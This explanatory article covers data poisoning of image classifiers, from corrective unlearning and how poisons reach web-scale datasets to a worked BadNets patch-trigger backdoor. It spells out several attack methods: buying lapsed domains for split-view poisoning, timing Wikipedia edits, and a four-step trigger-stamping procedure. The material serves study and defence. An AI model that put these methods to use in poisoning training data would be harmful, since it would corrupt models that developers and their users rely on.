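# Data poisoning attacks on image classifiers and their use in testing defences

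## What is data poisoning, and what must a repair undo?

In a data poisoning attack on an image classifier, the attacker changes some of the training images, their labels, or both, so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Some attackers want the model to misclassify any image that carries a secret mark. Others want it to misclassify one particular image, and a few want to make it less accurate overall. The developer often discovers the attack only after paying for the training and perhaps after releasing the model, and by then nobody can list all the images the attacker tampered with.

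### How a classifier learns, and what a false label does

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one score for each class it knows, such as cat, car or frog. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers that govern the arithmetic, the weights, usually start out random. Training adjusts them. The developer supplies pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, where $x_n$ is an image and $y_n$ is its label, the name of the class it supposedly belongs to. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the network's output $f_w(x_n)$ fits the label, and training searches for weights $w$ that make the average loss small:

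$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_n, f_w(x_n)\big).$$

Developers use the cross-entropy loss because it changes smoothly with the weights. A count of errors could not guide the search, because the choice of the highest score is piecewise constant and so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as course notes from Duke University explain. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. The chain rule yields the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each training step uses a small batch of images to move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

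Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the scores 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog, which come from a Georgia Tech lecture. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. If the picture is labelled "cat", the loss is $-\ln 0.13 \approx 2.04$, and the training step raises the cat score and lowers the car score. If an attacker has changed the label to "car", the loss is only 0.14, and the step raises the car score further and lowers the cat score. The training procedure is the same in both cases, because the label is its only information about what the picture really shows.

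A poisoned sample is a training image whose pixels, label or both an attacker has changed. The poison rate is the share of such samples in the training set. Rates of 1% or less are common. Even in an average over $N$ images, so small a share can matter if the attacker picks an error that the clean images do not contradict. Suppose the attacker stamps a small white square on some training pictures and labels them all "airplane". No clean picture contains the square, so training on clean pictures does not move the weights away from the rule "white square means airplane". Researchers call such a pattern a trigger, and the hidden rule a backdoor.

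Two classes matter in such an attack. The victim class is the one whose test images the attacker wants the model to misread, and the target class is the one the attacker wants it to answer with. (Some attacks have no single victim class: any picture with the trigger should go to the target.) To measure how well the attack worked, researchers collect a set $T$ of attacked test images, which the model has not seen in training, and compute the poison success rate, the share that the model assigns to the target class $t$:

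$$\text{poison success rate} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}[f_w(x) = t].$$

Many papers call this measure the "attack success rate". If $T$ includes pictures that already belong to the target class, even an accurate, unpoisoned model will score above zero, at about 10% with ten equally common classes. If the attacker wants only one picture misread, the rate for any one model is either 0 or 100%, so getting a meaningful percentage requires repeating the attack many times.

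Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. A competent backdoor attacker wants a high poison success rate without lowering clean accuracy, because a drop would prompt the developer to look at the data.

### The test material

Researchers mostly study these attacks on small public datasets, where it is practical to train a network dozens of times. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which studies how to trace a model's errors back to poisoned training images, uses three such datasets.

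The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, from airplane to truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same total number of images, but spreads them over 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images in each. Five hundred poisoned images make up 1% of either training set, but they equal a tenth of one class's training images in CIFAR-10 and all of one class's training images in CIFAR-100.

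Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai made it so that people could test ideas without having to use the full set. The page for TensorFlow's *imagenette* lists 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images in the current version, and 12,894 and 500 in an older one, so the same poison rate means a different number of poisoned images in each version. Imagenette's images are larger than CIFAR's, even in the reduced variants, where the shorter side is 160 or 320 pixels.

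The *Delta-Influence* experiments use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. These networks are built around shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, making deep networks easier to train.

### Repair with partial knowledge

Once a developer knows that someone has tampered with the training data, the aim is a model without the attacker's rule in it, preferably without the cost of starting over. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this problem a formal definition. Corrective unlearning means removing the harm done by manipulated data from a trained model when the developer knows only some of that data. The definition has four ingredients:

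- the training set $S_{tr}$, on which the developer trained the original model $M_o$;
- the manipulated set $S_m \subset S_{tr}$, which contains every poisoned sample;
- the identified subset $S_f \subseteq S_m$, the poisoned samples that the developer has found, with $\alpha = |S_f|/|S_m|$ as its share of the whole;
- the affected domain $\mathcal{D}_m$, the inputs on which the manipulation makes the model worse.

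An unlearning method takes $M_o$, $S_{tr}$ and $S_f$ and returns a repaired model $M_u$. It does not receive $S_m$, and its only information about the type of manipulation comes from the examples in $S_f$.

Two scores then judge the repaired model, both against the correct labels $y$:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \Pr[M_u(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m], \qquad \text{retained accuracy} = \Pr[M_u(x) = y \mid x \notin \mathcal{D}_m].$$

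For a backdoor, the affected domain is every picture that carries the trigger, so retained accuracy is clean accuracy after the repair. Corrected accuracy is a stricter test than poison success rate. If a repaired model guesses at random among the nine classes other than "airplane" whenever the white square is present, its poison success rate is zero, but its corrected accuracy on pictures from those nine classes is about 11%.

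The ideal result is the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch without any of $S_m$. Goel and colleagues suggest comparing methods by the share $\alpha$ they need before corrected accuracy reaches some constant fraction of the ideal model's, say 0.9. A method that gets there at $\alpha = 0.1$ is far more useful than one that needs $\alpha = 0.9$.

The affected domain is the hardest part of this definition to apply. A researcher who planted the trigger can specify it easily, but a real developer would find this much harder. Goel and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when attackers hide which image they are targeting and when they want to lower accuracy everywhere. In the first case, the domain may be a single image. In the second, it is the whole input space, so there are no unaffected inputs on which to measure retained accuracy.

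### Why retraining without the known poisons can fail

The word "unlearning" comes from privacy research. Data-protection laws in the European Union, California and Canada prompted work on how to honour a user's deletion request after a model has learned from that user's data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) states the usual goal, which is to change a trained model so that its outputs approximate those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, using much less computation than retraining would. In that setting, retraining from scratch is the gold standard, and its only drawback is the computation it requires.

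That standard assumes that the list of samples to forget is complete. The assumption is natural in privacy work, where the user supplies the list, but a developer dealing with an attacker has no such list.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a rate of 1%, and the developer inspects a random 10,000 images by hand. If the developer recognises every poisoned image in that sample, they will find about 100, which makes $\alpha = 100/500 = 0.2$. Under random inspection, $\alpha$ is on average the share of the data inspected, so realistic values are small. The developer deletes the 100 poisoned images and retrains from new random weights on the remaining 49,900.

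The remaining 49,900 images still include 400 poisoned ones, so the poison rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. Goel and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models for 4,000 steps on batches of 512 images, or about 41 passes through the data. In a run like that, an average batch would contain about five poisoned images before the deletion and about four after it. The new model fully meets the privacy standard, since it was trained on none of the 100 deleted samples. But the other 400 carry the same trigger and the same false label, and the new model can learn the attacker's rule from them just as the old one did.

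Whether 400 are enough depends on the attack. They are enough for a small patch trigger. Goel and colleagues saw the same pattern of results with only 100 poisoned images in the training set, and with 500 poisoned, retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80% of them. These results are consistent, since finding 80% of 500 leaves 100. When they swapped labels between two classes, with no trigger, retraining helped steadily more as $\alpha$ grew. Retraining on the remaining data may therefore repair a model partly, or fully if too few poisoned images remain for the attack to work, but neither is guaranteed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes the setting in the same way and also rejects the naively retrained model as a gold standard.

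Methods that use less compute than retraining don't easily solve this problem. Many of them either approximate retraining on the remaining data or fine-tune on it, and that data still contains the 400 poisons. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, judge that current unlearning methods offer little benefit over retraining.

The developer can sometimes use the 100 known poisons to find the other 400. According to Goel and colleagues, whether this works depends on how many poisons the developer already has, how many dimensions the data has, and how hard the manipulation is to tell from ordinary variation. They cite lower bounds in learning theory which suggest that the search may be impossible with few examples of a subtle change in high-dimensional data. Even with all 500 poisons, the developer would have fewer examples than the 3,072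 numbers in one CIFAR image. The main difficulty in privacy deletion is the amount of computation it takes. Corrective unlearning adds a statistical problem, because the method has to generalise from the known poisons to the unknown ones.

In other respects the corrective task is the easier of the two. The developer owes the attacker no privacy, so the method need not prove that it has removed every trace of each deleted sample. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about guarantees for single samples. Deleting good data at a user's request also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, whereas removing something false that the model has learned should raise accuracy on the affected domain and might raise it elsewhere.

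### Starting from a poisoned sample or from an error

All of this assumes that the developer already has some poisoned training samples, perhaps from an audit or a tip-off about a bad data source. But often the first sign of poisoning is a user's report of an error, such as a truck classified as an airplane. Goel and colleagues explicitly exclude user reports and deliberate probing of the model from their scope. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2024 study, starts with one affected test point, meaning a test image that the poisoned model gets wrong because of the attack, and works back to the training images responsible. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much one training sample changed the model's loss on one test point.

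These are different problems, and a good result on one does not carry over to the other. The developer with 100 poisoned samples may not know which errors they produce. The developer with one misread truck doesn't know what caused the error, so $\alpha$ starts at zero and the first task is to detect the poisoned samples. In the formal definition, Goel and colleagues assume that everything in the identified subset is poisoned, but a search that starts from a test image returns a list of suspects, some of which may be clean. Deleting clean samples loses useful data, while any missed poisons stay in the training set and continue to support the backdoor.

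Mozafari and colleagues consider a third situation, in which the original training data is no longer available. The developer knows the type of corruption, makes a small set of new samples that imitate it, and uses those to correct the weights. This requires a more detailed diagnosis, because the developer must know what a trigger looks like to imitate it, and a single misclassified truck may not reveal that.

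## How do manipulated images enter a training set, and what can an attacker change?

A developer who knows how the images reached the training set can rule out some kinds of tampering. The owner of a web page can replace an image but cannot change the caption that someone else's dataset attaches to it. An outside annotator can usually change only the labels. The publisher of a dataset controls both images and labels, and the supplier of a pretrained model may also have controlled the training.

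### Routes into the training data

The maintainers of most very large image datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to publish the pictures themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LAION-5B, a list of five billion captioned addresses whose pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Each user downloads the pictures from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers did. The list alone does not guarantee that a user receives the picture the caption describes, and nobody can check billions of pictures by eye.

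When labelling is outsourced, the developer already has the images and a contractor supplies the labels. A contractor can mislabel a cat as a car through dishonesty or fatigue. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies, warns that data collected or curated by a third party may be wrong by accident or by intent, and that the user has to verify it. The pattern of the false labels matters more for repairing the data than the motive does. Random mistakes are scattered across all the classes, whereas an attacker can put every false label where it does the most harm.

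Users are a third source. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, takes as its standard case a system whose operators keep fine-tuning the model on data from daily use. Anyone who can submit a picture to such a system may be supplying a training image, and if the interface lets users correct wrong answers, the same person may also be supplying the label. In federated learning, participants train on their own machines and share little of the underlying data, so the developer may have no images to inspect when something goes wrong.

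The fourth route is a dataset or model from a third party. The NSA warns that errors in third-party data can carry over to every model that builds on a compromised one. Lapid and Dubin (2025), of the company DeepKeep, demonstrate this in *Losing Control* with ControlNets, add-ons that let a user steer an image generator with an outline or a depth map. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 1,100 ControlNets, and according to Lapid and Dubin, anyone could upload one with little or no verification. They trained their own on 1,000 images, ten of them poisoned. A small logo in the steering image then produced explicit content in 64% to 98% of tests, depending on the dataset and the generator. The tests used image generators, but a poisoned classifier can spread in the same way, and its new owner may have no training set to check for poisoned images.

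### The price of a share in a web dataset

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an outsider with little money could do this.

In split-view poisoning, a dataset's maintainers and its later users see different content at the same web address. A domain lapses when its holder stops paying the recurring fee, and anyone can then register it. An attacker can check the dataset's published list of image addresses for lapsed domains, buy the ones that host the most listed pictures per dollar, and put new pictures at the old addresses. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset receives the attacker's pictures under the original captions. The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

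Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, and counted a domain only if it had lapsed and a registrar was offering it for sale. They report in the text that $1,000 would buy control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in a dataset, but their table gives lower bounds of 0.01% to 0.61%. The difference matters little, because even the table's 0.05% for LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, is about 200,000 images, and $60 a year would buy 0.01%, or about 41,000. Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains, about 6.5% for PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, compared with 0.3% for the English part of LAION-5B. But $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of even a new list, COYO-700M, on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

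An attack on an old list can work only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in that dataset and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. By this strict count, over 800 downloads in six months would have been open to poisoning. The researchers poisoned none of them, and their server returned "not found" for every image request.

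They tested the effect on a model separately, on their own machines. They trained one CLIP-style model, which learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a new picture by finding the class name that fits it best. They chose captions from LAION-400M whose pictures an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of those pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. For ten target classes, the attack made the model give a particular picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. A similar attack, which aimed to make an image safety filter reject a harmless picture, worked more than 90% of the time. These results show that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions. They are weaker evidence about a ResNet-18 trained on ten fixed classes, which learns in a different way and from far fewer images.

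The second method, frontrunning, applies to datasets that copy a public site at fixed times. Wikipedia took a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order. If $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, the copying time of article $i$ is roughly

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where the bracket is the delay before the same article's turn in the previous snapshot. This estimate was usually right to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before its turn, and although a moderator might undo the edit an hour later, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of articles were open to this, before allowing for Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing. The danger is mainly to language models, though some image datasets also list pictures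 from Wikipedia articles.

To check whether anyone had already carried out this attack, the team looked for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, an older captioned dataset, but it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, though this is weak evidence that no attack had occurred. More than 40% of the dataset's images had changed in some way since its release, and the team examined only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains, so they could have missed a small, careful attack.

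### Countermeasures, and practice since 2023

Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that does not match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted such hashes after a warning from Carlini and colleagues, who also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

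A strict hash check discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, because websites routinely resize and recompress their images. The check would reject the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft a different picture with the same perceptual hash. No hash can help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainers first collected it.

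A site can protect its snapshots from bad edits by copying its articles in random order. If the copying takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, roughly 90% of articles ($1 - 2.5/24$) are safe from an edit made at an arbitrary time. Alternatively, the site can hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the moderators' corrections before releasing it.

Practice has changed unevenly. Three large datasets released after the first version of the Carlini study still had no hashes. *AI Data Security* now recommends hashes, digital signatures and a record of where each item came from, and according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, it warns of both split-view poisoning and frontrunning by name. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores copies of its images, partly because other people can change what a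 web link leads to. Copyright prevents most datasets from doing the same, and researchers still download images from bare lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs distributed as web addresses. Its download program guards against incomplete files and error pages disguised as images, and replaces each dead link with another from the list. These precautions address damaged downloads, but detecting an intact image substituted by a domain's new owner would require a comparison with the original.

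Records of where images came from can help developers repair a poisoned dataset as well as prevent poisoning. If a developer identifies 100 poisoned images that all came from one domain, every other image from that domain is suspect, and checking those takes far less work than inspecting a random fifth of the dataset. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the poison over many domains, but then has to buy more of them.

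### Changed labels and clean labels

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on seven axes, including how visible the change is and whether the attack adapts over time. For someone who has to repair a classifier, four questions matter most: what the attacker changed, what they want, what they had to know, and how many samples the attack needs. The survey does not include the number of samples among its axes.

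It is more useful to classify attacks by whether the label still fits what a person would see in the picture, as it does in a clean-label attack but not in a changed-label attack. The survey instead distinguishes attacks that change labels, images, or both, and treats "clean-label attack" as another name for changing images only. But changing only an image can also make its label false. In split-view poisoning, for example, an attacker who buys the domain hosting a picture captioned "airplane" can replace the picture with one of a truck.

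Whether an attacker changes the labels affects how easily people can find and repair poisoned samples. An inspector who compares pictures with labels will notice a truck labelled "airplane", with or without a trigger in the corner, but will pass a slightly altered frog labelled "frog". Once the developer has found samples with changed labels, they can simply restore the correct ones. A picture of a truck with a white square on it and the label "truck" even teaches the model that the square is irrelevant. In a clean-label attack, the label is already correct, so the developer has to delete the image or undo its effect on the model.

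Most backdoor attacks change both the image and its label, but some change only one. Zhao and colleagues cite a method by Turner and colleagues that adds triggers to images whose labels remain plausible, and another, FLIP, that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. Keeping the labels plausible takes extra work and brings the attacker little benefit if nobody inspects the data. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers who poison uncurated web data don't need to fool a human viewer.

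### What the attacker wants

An attacker may aim to reduce the classifier's accuracy in general, make it confuse two classes, make it misclassify one chosen image, or control how it classifies any image that carries a trigger.

Authors disagree on which of these attacks to call "targeted". *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) calls backdoors targeted and contrasts them with indiscriminate label flipping. Zhao and colleagues put backdoors and targeted attacks in separate categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also lists backdoor, targeted and clean-label poisoning separately. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who sort by technique, put all of them in a single entry. Both uses of "targeted" are reasonable, because a backdoor attacker usually chooses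 the answer the model will give but not which pictures will receive it. Here a targeted attack always means one aimed at a chosen, unaltered test image, so a backdoor is not targeted.

Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack from 2020, shows how much classifications of attacks can differ. It aims to make a model misclassify one chosen image, so it is targeted in the narrow sense, but Zhao and colleagues cite it among attacks that lower a model's overall performance. This is probably because they group it with other methods that use bilevel optimisation, in which the attacker adjusts the poisons while accounting for how training will respond to them. Many of those methods do aim at general damage. A developer who relied on that grouping would monitor clean accuracy, which an attack on one image barely changes.

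Khan and Abusaqer's experiment shows that a classifier's accuracy on clean images can reveal wrong training labels but miss a backdoor. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. When they gave 400 of the pictures random wrong labels, the accuracy of one linear model fell from 90.1% to 87.7%, and with 1,600 wrong labels it fell to 83.0%. When they instead stamped a white square of three by three pixels on 400 pictures and labelled them all "0", accuracy stayed at 90.1%, but the model classified 98.6% of stamped test digits as zeros. Wrong labels had less effect on a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It never lost more than 0.8 percentage points on these digits, even with a fifth of the labels wrong. None of the models was a deep network, and the lowest poison rate, 5%, is high for backdoor research.

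### What the attacker knows, and how many samples it takes

Security researchers classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the network's design, its weights and the training data. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, perhaps the design but not the full data. Zhao and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs.

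That last description fits a system under continual retraining better than a first training run. An attacker who plants pictures before training starts has no model to query and no trained weights to inspect, because neither exists yet. If the victim will fine-tune a public model, however, its starting weights are available to everyone. Otherwise, the attacker can train a stand-in, or surrogate, model on similar data, design the poisons against it, and hope that they also work on the real one. Stamping a square on some pictures requires no model, only access to the training data and a target class that the classifier will have.

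The number of samples is the hardest of the four to compare, because a share and a count can give opposite impressions. The 1,000 pictures in the LAION-400M simulation are a tiny share of that dataset, but they would make up 2% of CIFAR-10's training set. Lapid and Dubin's lowest poison rate, 1%, was much higher than the LAION-400M share but amounted to only ten images. The count largely determines the resources an attacker needs. The size of each change matters too. The survey describes a backdoor by Alberti and colleagues that alters only one pixel per picture, but across the dataset.

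Attacks that cause broader errors tend to need more samples. Causing one specific error, such as classifying images with a white square as "airplane", can take few. Lowering accuracy everywhere usually takes many more, because the false examples have to compete with correct ones for every class. Making the classifier confuse two classes takes a number in between. The label swap that Goel and colleagues tested, known as Interclass Confusion, is an attack of this kind.

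The table gives the usual form of each attack. "Few" means about 1% of the training set or less. The actual number depends on the dataset, the model and how strongly the attacker alters each image.

| Attack | What changes | What the attacker wants | Knowledge needed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger (BadNets) | Pixels and label | Any image with the trigger goes to the target class | None of the model | Few; 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 can be enough |
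| Smooth trigger | Pixels and label | Any image with the trigger goes to the target class | None of the victim's weights; a surrogate can help in designing the pattern | Usually few |
| Witches' Brew | Pixels only; label stays correct | One chosen image goes to the target class | Similar training data and a surrogate model; knowing the network's design helps | Usually few |
| Label flipping | Label only | Usually general damage | None of the model | Usually many |
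| Interclass Confusion | Label only | Two classes become hard to tell apart | None of the model | A sizeable part of the two classes |
| Indiscriminate attacks | Pixels, label or both | General damage | From none to full knowledge, depending on the method | Usually many |

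## How does a small patch plant a backdoor?

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the patch trigger in *BadNets*, where the attacker is a company that trains networks for customers. The customer sends a network design and training data, gets back a trained model, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on pictures the company has never seen. A dishonest company therefore has to return a model that makes errors only when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues called such a model a BadNet, and researchers now use the name for the attack.

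### The procedure

The attacker chooses a patch, a place for it and a target class $t$. The rest takes four steps:

1. Pick some training images at random.
2. Overwrite the pixels at the chosen place with the patch, leaving all other pixels alone.
3. Change the label of each stamped image to $t$.
4. Train the network in the usual way, or wait for the victim to do so.

If $P$ is the set of pixels under the patch and $q_j$ is the patch's value at pixel $j$, a training pair $(x, y)$ becomes $(x', t)$ with

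$$x'_j = \begin{cases} q_j & \text{if } j \in P,\\ x_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After training, the attacker puts the same patch on any new picture to get the answer $t$.

Gu and colleagues kept each chosen picture in the training set with its true label and added a copy with the patch and a false label. In some runs they also changed the learning rate or the batch size because training would not otherwise converge, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that such an attacker can still succeed. They planted a backdoor in a standard residual network, without changing its training procedure, using 75 stamped pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000.

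### The original experiments

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional layers that classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues first checked that this corner was dark in every clean picture.

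They tested the single pixel on all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. On digits stamped with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

The researchers then tried a harder version, in which the patch makes the network read each digit as the next one, so that a stamped 3 is read as a 4. It worked on more than 99% of stamped digits. Because the output depends on the original digit, the network must have combined the patch with the rest of the picture. In the network's first layer, the researchers found filters that seemed to respond only to the patch.

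The second set of experiments used 8,612 images of American traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. The attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger in training | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limits | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits |
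|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracies on clean images as comparable, which is fair for the square and the flower. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three cases, by 12 points with the bomb, and a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. In another version of the attack, the model was trained to assign signs stamped with the yellow square to random wrong classes, and its accuracy on stamped signs fell to 1.3%. A model without the backdoor still classified 82% of the same stamped signs correctly, so the square was not simply hiding the sign.

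The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was one photograph of one sign, but it shows that a trigger pasted digitally into training pictures can work as a physical object.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the backdoor survives when a customer adapts the model to a new task. They kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored American sign model and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model adapted from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The paper's abstract gives a larger average drop, 25%, when the trigger is present. That drop appeared only after the researchers found the neurons that responded to the trigger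 and multiplied their input weights by 20, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do.

### Why so few pictures are enough

A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how the patch works. Suppose a training set holds $N = 50{,}000$ pictures of digits, half 7s and half 1s, in which the brightness $x_j$ of each pixel $j$ ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier has one weight $w_{cj}$ for each class $c$ and pixel $j$, and its score for a class is $s_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}x_j$. The attacker takes $k$ of the 7s, sets $d$ pixels in the black corner of each to brightness $a$, and labels these pictures "1".

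Under the cross-entropy loss, a picture $x$ with label $y$ contributes this gradient to each weight:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{cj}} = \big(p_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[y = c]\big)\,x_j,$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. In a clean picture, $x_j = 0$ at every pixel under the patch, so the contribution there is exactly zero. In a poisoned picture, the contribution is $(p_1 - 1)a$ for class 1, which is always negative, and $p_7 a$ for class 7, which is always positive. Training moves the weights against the gradient. Every poisoned picture therefore raises the patch weights for class 1 and lowers them for class 7, and no picture in the training set does the opposite. Ordinary pixels rarely get such consistent treatment. A pixel in the middle of the picture is bright in many 7s and many 1s, so much of its gradient cancels out.

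Let $G$ be the amount by which the patch raises the score for "1" relative to the score for "7", and let $\rho = k/N$ be the poison rate. A training step on the whole dataset with learning rate $\eta$ increases $G$ by

$$\Delta G = 2\,\eta\,\rho\,d\,a^2\,(1 - \bar p_1),$$

where $\bar p_1$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to "1" on the poisoned pictures. Suppose the rest of the picture gives every 7 a fixed lead of 6 over "1", equivalent to a probability of 99.75%. The attack succeeds once $G$ exceeds 6. With nine white pixels and a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 390 steps if there are 500 poisons and about 1,940 if there are 100. Both fit within the 4,000 steps for which Goel and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models. Deleting 400 of the 500 poisons slows the growth of the patch weights to a fifth of its former speed, but the remaining 100 still push in the same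 direction and nothing pushes back.

The example is simpler than a real classifier in two relevant ways. First, the corner of a colour photograph is seldom black, so clean CIFAR images do affect the weights there, though not very consistently. Second, the example is linear, so the patch adds the same amount to a class's score whatever the digit and could not turn 3s into 4s and 4s into 5s. A deep network can do that, and it can also learn to detect the exact pattern of the patch, which is rare in clean photographs.

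Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested these factors on real classifiers. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned pictures by a number $\beta$, raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1, and measured how quickly the loss on stamped test pictures fell. It fell faster with more poisons and with larger or more visible triggers, which fits the factors $\rho$, $d$ and $a^2$. A linear classifier trained on poisoned 7s and 1s had high weights in the bottom right corner, where the patch was. But most of the experiments poisoned 10% of the data, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how few poisons it needs.

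### What happens when very few poisons remain

With only ten poisons, the same calculation gives about 19,400 steps, and training would end long before the patch outweighed the digit. Time is one limit on the attack. Another is weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull, the patch weights stop growing when it balances the push from the poisons. In the example, the patch can overcome a lead of 6 only if

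$$\rho > \frac{6\lambda}{d\,a^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the value Goel and colleagues use, the threshold is about 17 pictures in 50,000. That number holds only for this artificial example, but real networks should also have some threshold. Cinà and colleagues found settings with strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights) where a classifier was accurate on clean pictures and the backdoor did not work. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

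When there are only a few poisoned pictures, a large network can also fit their wrong labels without relying on the patch, by memorising each picture from details unique to it.

Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack succeeded even with only 10% of the training set stamped. That 10% is now the top of the range researchers test. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that pairs 12 backdoor attacks with 16 defences, uses poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. The lowest rate is equivalent to 50 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

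### Why clean accuracy hardly moves

The poisoned 7s are still 7s with a false label, so they also push the weights under the digit's strokes in the wrong direction. Without the patch, 500 poisoned 7s would be indistinguishable from the other 24,500, so the classifier could at best give every 7 a 2% probability of being a "1", and it would still classify them all as "7". With the patch in the corner to separate the two groups, it can fit both almost perfectly. Once it does, $\bar p_1$ is close to 1 on the poisons, so the factor $1 - \bar p_1$ is close to zero and the wrong push on the strokes fades.

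*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, a model with a patch backdoor was 81.2% accurate and an unpoisoned model 81.4%. On pictures stamped with the patch, the poisoned model's accuracy was 10.1% and the unpoisoned model's 77.8%. The poisoned model was the most successful of 50, so these figures overstate the attack's typical success.

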